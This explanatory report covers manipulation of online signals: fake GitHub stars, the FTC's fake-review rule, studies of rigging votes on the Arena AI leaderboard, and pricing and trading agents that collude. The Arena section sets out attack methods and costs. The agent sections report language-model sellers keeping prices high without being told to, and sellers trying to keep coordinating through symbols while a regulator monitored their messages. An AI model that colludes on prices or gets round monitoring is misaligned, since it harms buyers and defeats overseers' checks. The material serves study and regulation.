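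The researchers tested the detector on a known malware campaign, where it found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. Its false alarms are harder to count. GitHub had deleted 90% of the repositories with suspected campaigns, compared with 5% of a random sample. This supports the detector, but GitHub may have deleted many of them for other reasons. The researchers think most of them contained malware, and their names often promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots.

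Fake stars brought in little real attention. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, but about 0.04% fewer from then on. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month, about five times the figure for fake stars.

Hao He and colleagues warn that buying stars may not itself cause projects to lose users' interest, because inexperienced developers may be more likely to buy stars and also less able to keep users interested. Even so, the results suggest that purchased stars are a poor investment for a project that wants lasting users. Someone spreading malware may need to attract users for only a few days, and 84% of the repositories with suspected campaigns were active for less than ten days. The patterns in the records don't show whether people, scripts or AI agents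 operated the accounts.

### The US rule on fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has had a specific rule against fake reviews since October 21, 2024. According to Mondaq, the rule bans creating, buying or spreading reviews by people who never used the product or who misrepresent their experience with it. It also bans rewards that depend on a review being positive or negative, which covers the Facebook refunds.

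The legality of an AI-generated review in the United States depends on whether the reviewer used the product and describes the experience truthfully, so Spero is too broad in describing such reviews as illegal. A customer who has a chatbot polish an honest review breaks Yelp's policy but probably not the FTC's rule.

The rule also covers fake signs of social media influence, such as followers or views generated by bots (Kelley Drye, 2025). It might also cover GitHub stars if a court treated GitHub as social media.

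According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the FTC can take violators straight to federal court and ask for penalties of more than $53,000 per violation. If each fake review counted as a violation, the maximum penalty for one would be more than 2,700 times the $19 cost of a review in the earlier example, so even a small chance of paying it should deter a seller.

Enforcement has started slowly. The FTC sent its first warning letters under the reviews rule to ten unnamed companies on December 22, 2025, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). The letters were not findings that the companies had broken the rule. Inside Privacy reports that the FTC and the Justice Department later sued Premium Home Service for civil penalties, partly under the same rule.

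Penalties also deter only sellers who expect to pay them. In the Amazon study, Sherry He and her colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China. The FTC may find it hard to collect from these sellers, so their main risk is probably still that Amazon will delete their reviews or close their accounts.

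## Votes on a public ranking of AI models

Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote, tries to hide which models its voters are judging, whereas anyone who posts a fake review knows which product it is about. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names right after the vote, and later votes on the same answers don't count towards the ranking.

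Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by users' votes. Arena (2026) reports that more than 10 million people use it each month and that users have cast over 82 million votes in its rankings for text, images, video and other tasks. AI companies advertise their positions in these rankings, and traders on Polymarket bet on them.

### From votes to scores

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

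P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s(B) − s(A))/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them, and a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. Arena's software calculates the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable.

Suppose models A and B have each been in 20,000 battles against other models that all score 1,400. A won 60% of its battles and B won 59.6%, which gives them scores of about 1,470 and 1,467. If the other scores stay fixed, 201 fake votes for B would put it ahead. Voting against A would take only 135 fake votes, because a loss lowers a 60% win rate by more than a win raises it. If each model had been in only 2,000 battles, 21 fake votes for B would be enough. If B were 20 points behind after 20,000 battles, it would need about 1,400 fake votes.

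Chance alone could easily produce a three-point gap between A and B. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the range of places the model could plausibly hold, and treats models with overlapping spreads as tied. It also publishes a raw rank, which follows the scores and has no ties.

The top of the ranking can be extremely close. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the leader by removing two of 57,477 ratings. They found those two by searching the whole dataset for the most influential ratings, and an attacker can't delete other people's votes.

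### 696 votes and 45,000 prompts

An attacker who wants to help one model first has to recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that simple software could do this with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models they tested. They told Arena about this in August 2024, and Arena's team then supplied a simulation platform and helped write the paper.

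The simulation started from about 1.7 million real votes. A simulated attacker sent prompts and voted for or against the target model only when the software identified it. Huang and colleagues assumed that the software was right 95% of the time and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 prompts.

| Change in rank | Votes on the target | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
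| From 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper's headline figure of roughly a thousand votes refers to the middle column. The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because Arena chooses the models in each battle. If all 129 models in the ranking are equally likely to be chosen, each appears in about 1.6% of battles.

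The vote counts also seem to leave out mistaken votes. If the software wrongly detects the target model in 5% of the battles that don't include it, an attacker who sends 45,000 prompts will cast about 2,200 extra votes on the wrong models.

Huang and colleagues break the cost of an attack into three parts:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × a + N × b + d

N is the number of actions, m is the number each account can take before Arena blocks it, a is the price of an account, b is the cost of each action, and d is the one-off cost of the recognition software. The brackets mean rounding up. With no defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the total cost is roughly d, which is at most $440.

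Defences raise the attacker's other costs. If each account could send only 100 prompts, the 45,000 prompts needed to move from second to first place would require 450 accounts. If Arena rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare the software for each new one, at about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for all 45,000.

### Votes on other models

Huang and colleagues' attacker wasted more than 98% of the prompts. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced this waste by voting in battles that didn't involve the target. This works because a model's Bradley-Terry score depends on its opponents' scores. If A has often beaten B, a new win for B over C raises B's score, and A's score rises too because its past wins are now over a higher-scoring model.

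Min and colleagues also used about 1.7 million historical votes. In their basic test, the attacker knew the name of every model and nobody else was voting. The researchers tried to raise six models with an average rank of 92. After 20,000 votes, the new method had raised them by an average of ten places, compared with five for the best method that used only votes on the target model.

The paper's abstract says that "hundreds of new votes" can improve a model's ranking. That may be true for a model just behind the one above it, but on average 5,000 votes raised a model by only five places. Models near the top gained little. Those in third, fourth and fifth place rose by one place at most, although another model climbed from 12th to fifth.

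In a more realistic test, the attacker's software had to guess the models' names. The test covered 25 models and only about 23,000 historical votes, so each model had been in fewer than 2,000 battles on average. The targeted models rose an average of five places when the attacker had the full voting history and three with only the public scores.

These gains could last, because an invented vote stays in the record until Arena removes it. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary votes to the basic test, the targets lost only about one place.

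Min and colleagues found that suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. Discarding votes that contradicted a clear historical favourite was less effective, and the new method still raised its target model six or seven places. Their software could also recognise models from answers to prompts it had not seen in training, so rejecting repeated prompts might add much less than $99,000 to the cost of an attack.

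### What an attack would cost today

Castle points out that neither study shows what it would cost to manipulate Arena now. The $440 estimate was not the cost of attacking the real site, which, according to Huang and colleagues, had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users even before they began working with Arena. By January 2025, Arena was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's bot detector.

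Arena has since reported several changes in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). In July 2025 it tightened its limit on votes counted from very common prompts, which now discards about 10% of all votes. It also improved its detection of prompts that ask a model to identify itself, which account for less than 4% of votes. In September it began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". It described these votes as arbitrary, but didn't say how many there were or whether any were coordinated.

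Huang and colleagues tested a form of anomaly detection that compares each user's votes with the usual preferences. It caught attackers who voted at random in battles without the target model, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those battles. Arena could catch the second group by publishing slightly altered scores and looking for users whose votes follow the alterations, but everyone else would then see a less accurate ranking.

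Other features of the site may let an attacker use fewer prompts than in the simulations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that new and leading models may appear in more battles than others. If a leading model took part in 10% of battles (an invented figure), an attacker would need about 7,000 prompts, instead of 45,000, to vote on it 696 times. However, Arena gives less weight to battles between models that are often paired, so each of those votes might count for less.

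Arena also tells users they can vote as often as they like, and it lists no limit in its FAQ. The cost of an attack today depends mostly on how many votes an account can cast before Arena blocks it or ignores its votes, and outsiders don't know that number.

### Betting on the best model

On Polymarket, people can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. Castle reports that the contract pays out on the company whose model is highest in Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on December 31. If two models have exactly the same score, alphabetical order can decide the winner, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*. The rank spread doesn't affect the result, so a company can win by a fraction of a point even if Arena considers the models tied.

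Before such bets existed, AI companies and their investors had the most to gain from a false ranking. Now anyone who holds the right contract can profit from one, even with no connection to the winning company. A trader can also gain by voting against the leader. As in the "Earrings" case, the bet is on another site, so Arena would struggle to connect it to the votes.

An attack would pay under the same break-even condition as fake streams. Trading on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026 reached about $1.88 million, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have the best AI model on October 31?*. An attacker could win only a fraction of that, because volume counts every resale and other traders may not offer many cheap contracts. Trading on which model would be best on June 20 had reached only about $8,000 across the four outcomes listed in Polymarket Explorer's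 *Best AI model on June 20* (2026), which is too little to pay for hundreds of accounts.

Bets on new models may be easier targets. Traders also bet on whether the first Arena score of a new Claude Mythos model from Anthropic would reach 1,520, 1,530, 1,540 and 1,550, with a separate contract for each score. Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have a #1 AI model this year?* shows about $500,000 of trading on the four contracts. Their prices imply that the model scored between 1,530 and 1,540, so ten more points would have changed the result of one contract.

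Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it lists a model, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A model that has won half of 1,000 battles against equally good opponents needs 30 extra wins to gain ten points, while one that has won half of 10,000 needs about 300. After 1,000 battles, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 11 points. The attacker would also have to recognise a model that few people had used before.

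Some bets on AI models depend on automatically scored tests instead of votes, so fake accounts can't change the scores. Kalshi, for example, has a contract on which company will lead the coding ranking of LiveBench, a set of such tests, on December 31. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) that LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't succeed by memorising the answers. But the contract ignores any revision after the deadline, so a mistake in the ranking could still decide who gets paid.

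### No proven case of vote rigging

Nobody has publicly shown that anyone rigged Arena's votes to win a bet, or for any other reason. In January 2025 Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts. Castle describes the risk but doesn't report a case. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) collects Arena's updates from November 4 to December 3, 2026, and none of them mentions vote manipulation.

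This is only weak evidence that the votes are genuine. A careful attacker would try to vote like everyone else, and release notes mostly cover new models and features. Arena also earns money by evaluating models for AI companies, so it has a reason to protect its reputation. It has published its ranking code and some of its data, but outsiders would need the account records to check whether a single operator was behind many votes. There is no evidence of AI agents coordinating their votes, and both studies used simulated attackers.

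Companies can also distort the ranking without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and could choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of five points, the best score would be about ten points too high by luck alone.

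The study also found that Arena showed proprietary models in more battles than open ones. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. Arena still lets companies test several versions in private. Since September 2025, it has labelled the score of a model tested this way "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its public release.

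## Pricing agents that keep prices high without being told to

AI agents that set prices for sellers can learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable. Market prices can then rise above the competitive level without anyone deciding to rig them, whereas rigging the votes on Arena takes a deliberate decision. Economists have studied this kind of pricing mainly with a simple game in which two sellers repeatedly set prices.

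### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

In each round, both sellers choose a price at the same time. A unit costs them $1 to make. Suppose there are 100 potential buyers, and each buys one unit or nothing. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units. The 1 in the denominator represents buying nothing. The cheaper seller gets more of the buyers but not all of them, because the two products differ a little and some people prefer the dearer one.

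At the competitive benchmark, where neither seller can gain by changing only its own price, both charge $1.47, and each sells about 47 units and earns about $22 per round. A monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.92 for each, selling about 37 units and earning about $34 per product.

Two separate sellers would also like to charge $1.92, but each has a reason to cheat. A seller that cuts its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92 sells 62 units and earns $41 in that round, while the other earns only $20. If they play once, both will undercut. If they keep playing, the other seller can retaliate. A single round at $1.47 earns the cheater over $11 less than a round at the high price, which outweighs the $7 it gained from the cut. Two sellers who both expect retaliation may therefore keep their prices high without discussing it.

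### A table with 3,375 cells

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two algorithms play this game. The algorithms used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward in each situation. Each could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. Those two prices could combine into 225 situations, with 15 prices to choose from in each, so each algorithm kept a table of 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate, called Q, of the total profit that would follow from charging a particular price in a particular situation.

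After every round, the algorithm updates the cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price the algorithm set, and π is the profit it earned. s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for that situation. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how much weight the new experience gets. The discount factor δ, 0.95, makes later profits count for less.

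For example, suppose the cell for undercutting a high-priced rival holds 600. The algorithm undercuts and earns $41. But the best value in its table for the new situation is only 560, because the rival has answered earlier cuts with cuts of its own. The new estimate is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 560), or about 596. The estimate falls even though the cut brought in more money that round, and this is how the algorithm can learn to avoid price cuts. (The 600 and the 560 are invented.)

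To fill in its table, the algorithm also has to try prices that look bad. It picks every price at random at first, then does so less and less often. In the main experiment, it still picked at random two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% of the time after a million.

### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran the main experiment 1,000 times. On average, profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When both algorithms settled on the same price, the most common one was $1.78, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price of $1.47 to the monopoly price of $1.92.

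High prices alone do not show collusion, as Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, because sellers may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round and watched how the other responded. When both had been charging $1.78, the second algorithm cut its price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly $1.54. The first kept its price low too, which suggests that its learned strategy took retaliation into account. In most cases, both were back at their old prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first algorithm's discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

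Two further tests support the idea that the threat of retaliation kept prices up. Algorithms without memory can't retaliate, and they priced close to the competitive level. So did algorithms that gave little weight to future profits.

Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it. The profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. In many laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more, though some newer experiments have found more of it.

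### Would it happen outside the simulation?

With typical settings, the algorithms took about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues say that profits start to rise long before that, and that a company could train its algorithm in a simulation before using it. They add that financial markets can fit millions of rounds into days or even hours, although their model doesn't describe such markets.

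Training in advance has limited benefit because each pair of algorithms learns its own way of coordinating. When the researchers matched trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though that was still tens of thousands of rounds.

Another objection is that both sellers used the same kind of algorithm. Calvano and colleagues accept that similar programs may coordinate more easily and leave the question open. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* gives the objection some support, since its language model did not sustain collusion when paired with a different type of learning algorithm.

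The high prices don't depend on one particular combination of settings, at least for this type of algorithm. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and the average profit gain stayed between 70% and 90%. How much the algorithms explored did affect how well they learned. In the main experiment, both algorithms ended up with the best possible reply to each other in only about half of the runs, but they were so close in the rest that the average loss was 0.2%.

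### German petrol stations

German petrol stations offer some evidence from a real market. They have to report their prices to a public database, which lets researchers follow prices closely and pricing software track every competitor. Software that learns from market data became widely available to these stations in 2017.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so they had to infer it from how the stations behaved. Two of the researchers describe the method in a summary with the same main title, Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, they looked for sudden changes in four habits:

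- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these habits changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017. The timing makes the method more believable, but some stations may have changed their habits for other reasons, such as a new manager.

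Stations that buy the software may also differ from those that don't. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. This estimate could be wrong if brands introduced other improvements at the same time. However, margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. If the software or some other improvement had only made stations better at judging demand, margins probably would have risen there too.

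In areas with only two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing software. Margins were then almost 40% higher than in areas where no station had. The percentage refers to the station's margin, not the price of petrol, so a margin of ten cents per litre, for example, would rise to about 14 cents.

Stations in these areas also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Quick matching makes price cuts pointless, so it fits the theory of tacit collusion. But a station that just didn't want to lose customers would do the same. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

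The study can't show whether competing stations used the same software. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted a product from one company, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations shared a supplier, the supplier might have coordinated their prices without the algorithms needing to learn anything about each other.

### Sellers run by a language model

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, because they are already trained on large amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 as the two sellers. They kept the demand formula and costs from Calvano and colleagues, but each run lasted only 300 rounds.

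In every round, each agent received its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit. They didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also an AI agent. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. Both encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second allowed risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

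Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. With the second, the average price over the last 50 rounds was $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. A seller could easily choose either wording without thinking about competitors.

The second version might have lowered prices only because it told the agents something they didn't know. Earlier research had found that Q-learning algorithms can behave quite differently if they know that lower prices increase sales. But when Fish and colleagues asked 20 agents given the first version whether lower prices increase sales, all 20 said yes. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to rather than what they knew.

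The wording of the instructions mattered even more in an auction. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value. Agents told that higher bids win more often bid about the full value, and each kept an average profit of 0.6% of it. Agents told that lower bids cost less kept 11.5%.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so in February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was $1.79, well above the competitive level, and the median was $1.72. Average profit was $27.19 per round, a little under halfway from the competitive $22.29 to the monopoly $33.75. Two sellers who both charged $1.79 would each earn about $32, so in some runs the prices must have differed between sellers or been so high that they reduced the sellers' own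 profits.

### Did the agents fear a price war?

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to an early round, replaced the plans in an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. Prices were about four cents higher than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount. The notes therefore influence prices, though the researchers also deleted the agent's other notes each time, which may have affected prices too.

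Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so stated concern about price wars can't be the whole explanation.

The agents also responded only weakly to each other's prices. A ten-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut by the other in the next round of about one cent under the first version of the instructions and a fifth of a cent under the second. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with reward and punishment, but it is much milder than the retaliation in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Fish and colleagues also did not force one seller to cut its price to see how the other would respond.

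These experiments answer the objection about long training, but they only partly answer the one about identical sellers, because even the agents with different instructions were copies of GPT-4. When one agent had the first version of the instructions and the other had the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, and the one that charged less earned more.

### Messages, oversight and a threatening boss

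The sellers in these experiments faced a formula instead of real buyers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents as both buyers and sellers. In a double auction, both sides name prices, much as they do in a prediction market's order book.

Five sellers could supply metal at a cost of $80 per lot, and five buyers valued it at $100 per lot. Each buyer and seller could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. All the agents in the experiments below used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

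| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't send messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages made the sellers coordinate more, according to a language model that scored their written reasoning. Their asking prices also rose above $90 and moved closer together, but buyers often refused to pay them. The average trade price was only $90.52, and the sellers' total profit was lower than without messages. Judging from the figures, there were roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. With ten sessions per condition, the differences in trade price and profit could be due to chance.

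In the oversight test, the researchers told the sellers that a regulator was monitoring their messages and could revoke their licences. Another AI agent scored the messages for collusion. If the score reached the maximum, the sellers could send at most five characters at a time from then on. Some tried to keep coordinating with single symbols, such as a downward arrow, but coordination weakened and prices fell.

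An invented chief executive applied the pressure, warning sellers in a message that they would be "decommissioned" if they didn't maintain healthy profit margins. Trade prices jumped to about $96, and adding oversight made almost no difference. In the same message, the executive told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades, so a seller could have held out for a high price just to get a good score, without coordinating with anyone. The result shows that one paragraph from an employer can outweigh a warning from a regulator, but it is weaker evidence about collusion.

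### Laws about agreements

Competition law focuses on agreements because courts can examine evidence of them, such as emails and meetings. High prices may have innocent causes, and courts can't observe how managers would respond if a competitor cut its price. But two pricing algorithms can learn to retaliate against price cuts without leaving any emails. According to Clark and Ershov, a company that independently adopts such software breaks no law in most jurisdictions, even if prices end up as high as a cartel would have set them.

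Investigators can at least test pricing software. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could demand a company's algorithm and run it in a simulated copy of its market. Clark and Ershov propose that regulators could flag any algorithm that punishes price cuts, perhaps before a company starts using it.

This would be harder with language models, because changing one sentence in a model's instructions can change the prices it sets. A regulator would have to test each seller's exact instructions, and retest them whenever the seller edited them or the developer updated the model. Sellers also can't find out whether a model will collude by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. They also quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is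 not compliance."

US authorities have done more about software that competitors share. If several companies give their data to one supplier and follow its recommendations, the supplier can coordinate their prices, and a court may treat the arrangement as an agreement. Clark and Ershov report that by 2023 people had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department also sued, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage from using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

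New York and California passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. New York's law bans landlords from using software that coordinates rents. California's covers other industries too, but it applies only if the software is part of a conspiracy or someone pressures a company to adopt the recommended price.

The settlement and both laws deal with a supplier that connects competitors. Two sellers who write their own instructions for a language model, and let it read only public prices, have no such connection. Their models may come from the same developer, but the developer doesn't collect their data to recommend prices. These measures would probably not apply if the sellers' agents kept prices high.

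### The going rate

A buyer who finds two sellers charging about $1.78 will probably conclude that this is what the product costs. The buyer can't tell from those prices that competition would have brought them down to $1.47. Fake plays and fake reviews cost money, but sellers profit from this distortion, so they have no reason to end it.

The experiments leave out outsiders like the traders who brought Matt Mahan's odds back down. In the pricing games, only two to four sellers set the price, and buyers couldn't buy from anyone else. When Calvano and colleagues let a seller enter and leave their market at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, retaliation became mild, and cheating was often profitable. None of their other changes to the market weakened collusion as much.

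Anyone with an account can trade in a prediction market, so agents trying to hold a price there would have to deter every other trader, not just one known competitor. They would have the best chance in a thin market, where few people correct the price.

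## Do trading agents collude? A test that forces one of them to cheat

Trading agents can profit together without holding a price at a fixed level. If a few of them know more than everyone else and all hold back by trading less on what they know, the price moves less and each gets a better deal on every share. As with high prices, high profits alone don't show that the agents have learned to do this together, so researchers test what happens when one of them stops holding back.

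### Two traders who know the value

Economists usually study informed trading with a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. Tran and Yu let AI agents play a repeated version of it. In each round, people trade an asset that pays out its value at the end. Call v the difference between that value and what the asset is worth on average. In the example below, v is in dollars and has a standard deviation of $1. A round has three steps:

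1. Two informed traders learn v and place orders, x₁ and x₂, in thousands of shares.
2. Other people trade for reasons that have nothing to do with the value. Their combined order, u, is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 shares.
3. A market maker sees only the total, y = x₁ + x₂ + u, and sets the price at λy above its usual level. Everyone trades at that price.

The market maker can't tell who is informed, but a large total buy order suggests that the informed traders have good news, so the market maker raises the price. Tran and Yu fixed the price impact, λ, at 0.471, the value a rational market maker would choose if the informed traders competed.

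The first trader's average profit is (v − λ(x₁ + x₂))x₁, because the random orders cancel out on average. A larger order earns money on more shares but raises the price of all of them. The best order, given the other trader's, is x₁ = (v − λx₂)/(2λ). If both traders follow this rule, each orders v/(3λ), or 0.71v, where 0.71 is the trader's intensity. A cartel, which maximises the traders' joint profit, would order v/(2λ) in total, or 0.53v per trader.

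Suppose the asset is worth 60 cents more than usual.

| | Shares each trader buys | Average price rise | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 424 | $0.40 | $85 each |
| Both keep to the cartel | 318 | $0.30 | $95 each |
| One cheats on the cartel | 477 and 318 | $0.375 | $107 for the cheater, $72 for the other |

The cartel earns 9/8 of the competitive profit, and the price covers half the gap to the true value instead of two-thirds. If the market maker adjusted λ to the cartel's behaviour instead of using a fixed price rule, each trader would order 0.50v and the price would still cover half the gap.

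If the asset is worth 60 cents less than usual, both traders sell, and the price falls by 30 cents instead of 40. This kind of collusion therefore makes the price move less when the asset's value rises or falls, but doesn't push it to a level that someone has chosen. If prediction markets worked the same way, and informed traders learned that a candidate's chances had risen by 12 points, the price would rise by six points instead of eight. The price would be less accurate but would still move the right way on average, so the collusion wouldn't help someone who wants to make a losing candidate look like the favourite.

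The loss of accuracy is greater when more informed traders join the cartel. Ten competing traders move the price across 10/11 of the gap, while a cartel of ten would still move it only halfway. But larger cartels are harder to hold together. If the others respond to any cheating by competing forever, a cartel of two survives when its members value profit in the next round at least 53% as much as profit in this one, while a cartel of three needs 57%.

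An outsider would struggle to notice the cartel. In the example, it changes the price by only ten cents, while random orders typically move it by 47 cents in a round. Even someone who later learned every true value would need about 32 rounds before the shortfall reached two standard errors. The same noise hides cheating from the other members. The cheater in the table buys 159 more shares than agreed, while random orders typically add up to a net 1,000 shares bought or sold.

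### Punishment, or a shared mistake

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) had two Q-learners trade in an extended version of Kyle's market. Q-learners are the trial-and-error algorithms used in Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiment. Each algorithm's inputs were the asset's current value and the previous round's price and value.

Dou and colleagues added investors who ignore news and buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above. Their market maker also tries to avoid building up a large holding. They ran each experiment 1,000 times. Each run continued until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

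When many investors ignored news and there was little random trading, the algorithms' profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, or about 10% more than they would have earned by competing. The algorithms usually traded cautiously, but when the last price had moved further than the asset's value justified, both traded aggressively for about two rounds and then became cautious again.

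To test this, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected random order that moved the price against the algorithms. An order of 0.25% of a trader's usual size had no effect on the next round. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading, as if the price had crossed a threshold. When they removed the last price from the algorithms' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

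Heavy random trading makes this kind of monitoring impossible, yet the algorithms still earned more than the competitive profit because of a mistake in how they learned. In the earlier example, two competing informed traders each buy 424 shares. If the random traders happen to buy 1,500 shares, the price rises above the shares' value and each informed trader loses about $215. Each makes about $385 if the random traders happen to sell 1,500 instead, so the average profit is still $85.

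After the unlucky loss, an algorithm gives large orders a low score and stops placing them, so the score is never corrected. A score that is too high after the lucky gain is soon corrected, because the algorithm places the same order again. Bad luck affects large orders most, so the algorithm gradually abandons them. Dou and colleagues call this "over-pruning". Because both algorithms do it, they trade too little and earn more than if they had learned properly.

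Punishment appeared only when there was little random trading and many investors ignored news. In other conditions, the learning mistake drove the agents' behaviour instead. Without these investors, the market maker sets the price almost entirely by what the orders reveal. Informed traders then have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, and the price reflects too little of anyone's behaviour to show that someone has cheated.

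Both routes to higher profits, punishment and the learning mistake, made the market less liquid and its prices less informative and less accurate. Adding traders weakens both, but more random trading weakens punishment and strengthens the learning mistake. Algorithms that care more about future profits collude more through punishment, but this hardly affects the learning mistake.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. They call both routes collusion because the traders earn more than they would by competing, and any of them could gain for one round by trading harder at the others' expense. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the abstract of Dou and colleagues' paper rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent". His objection fits the learning mistake well but is weaker against the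 punishing algorithms, whose behaviour matches the usual meaning of tacit collusion. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the learning mistake might not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' narrower sense, but stress that it does similar damage to prices.

### Cheating in a copy of the market

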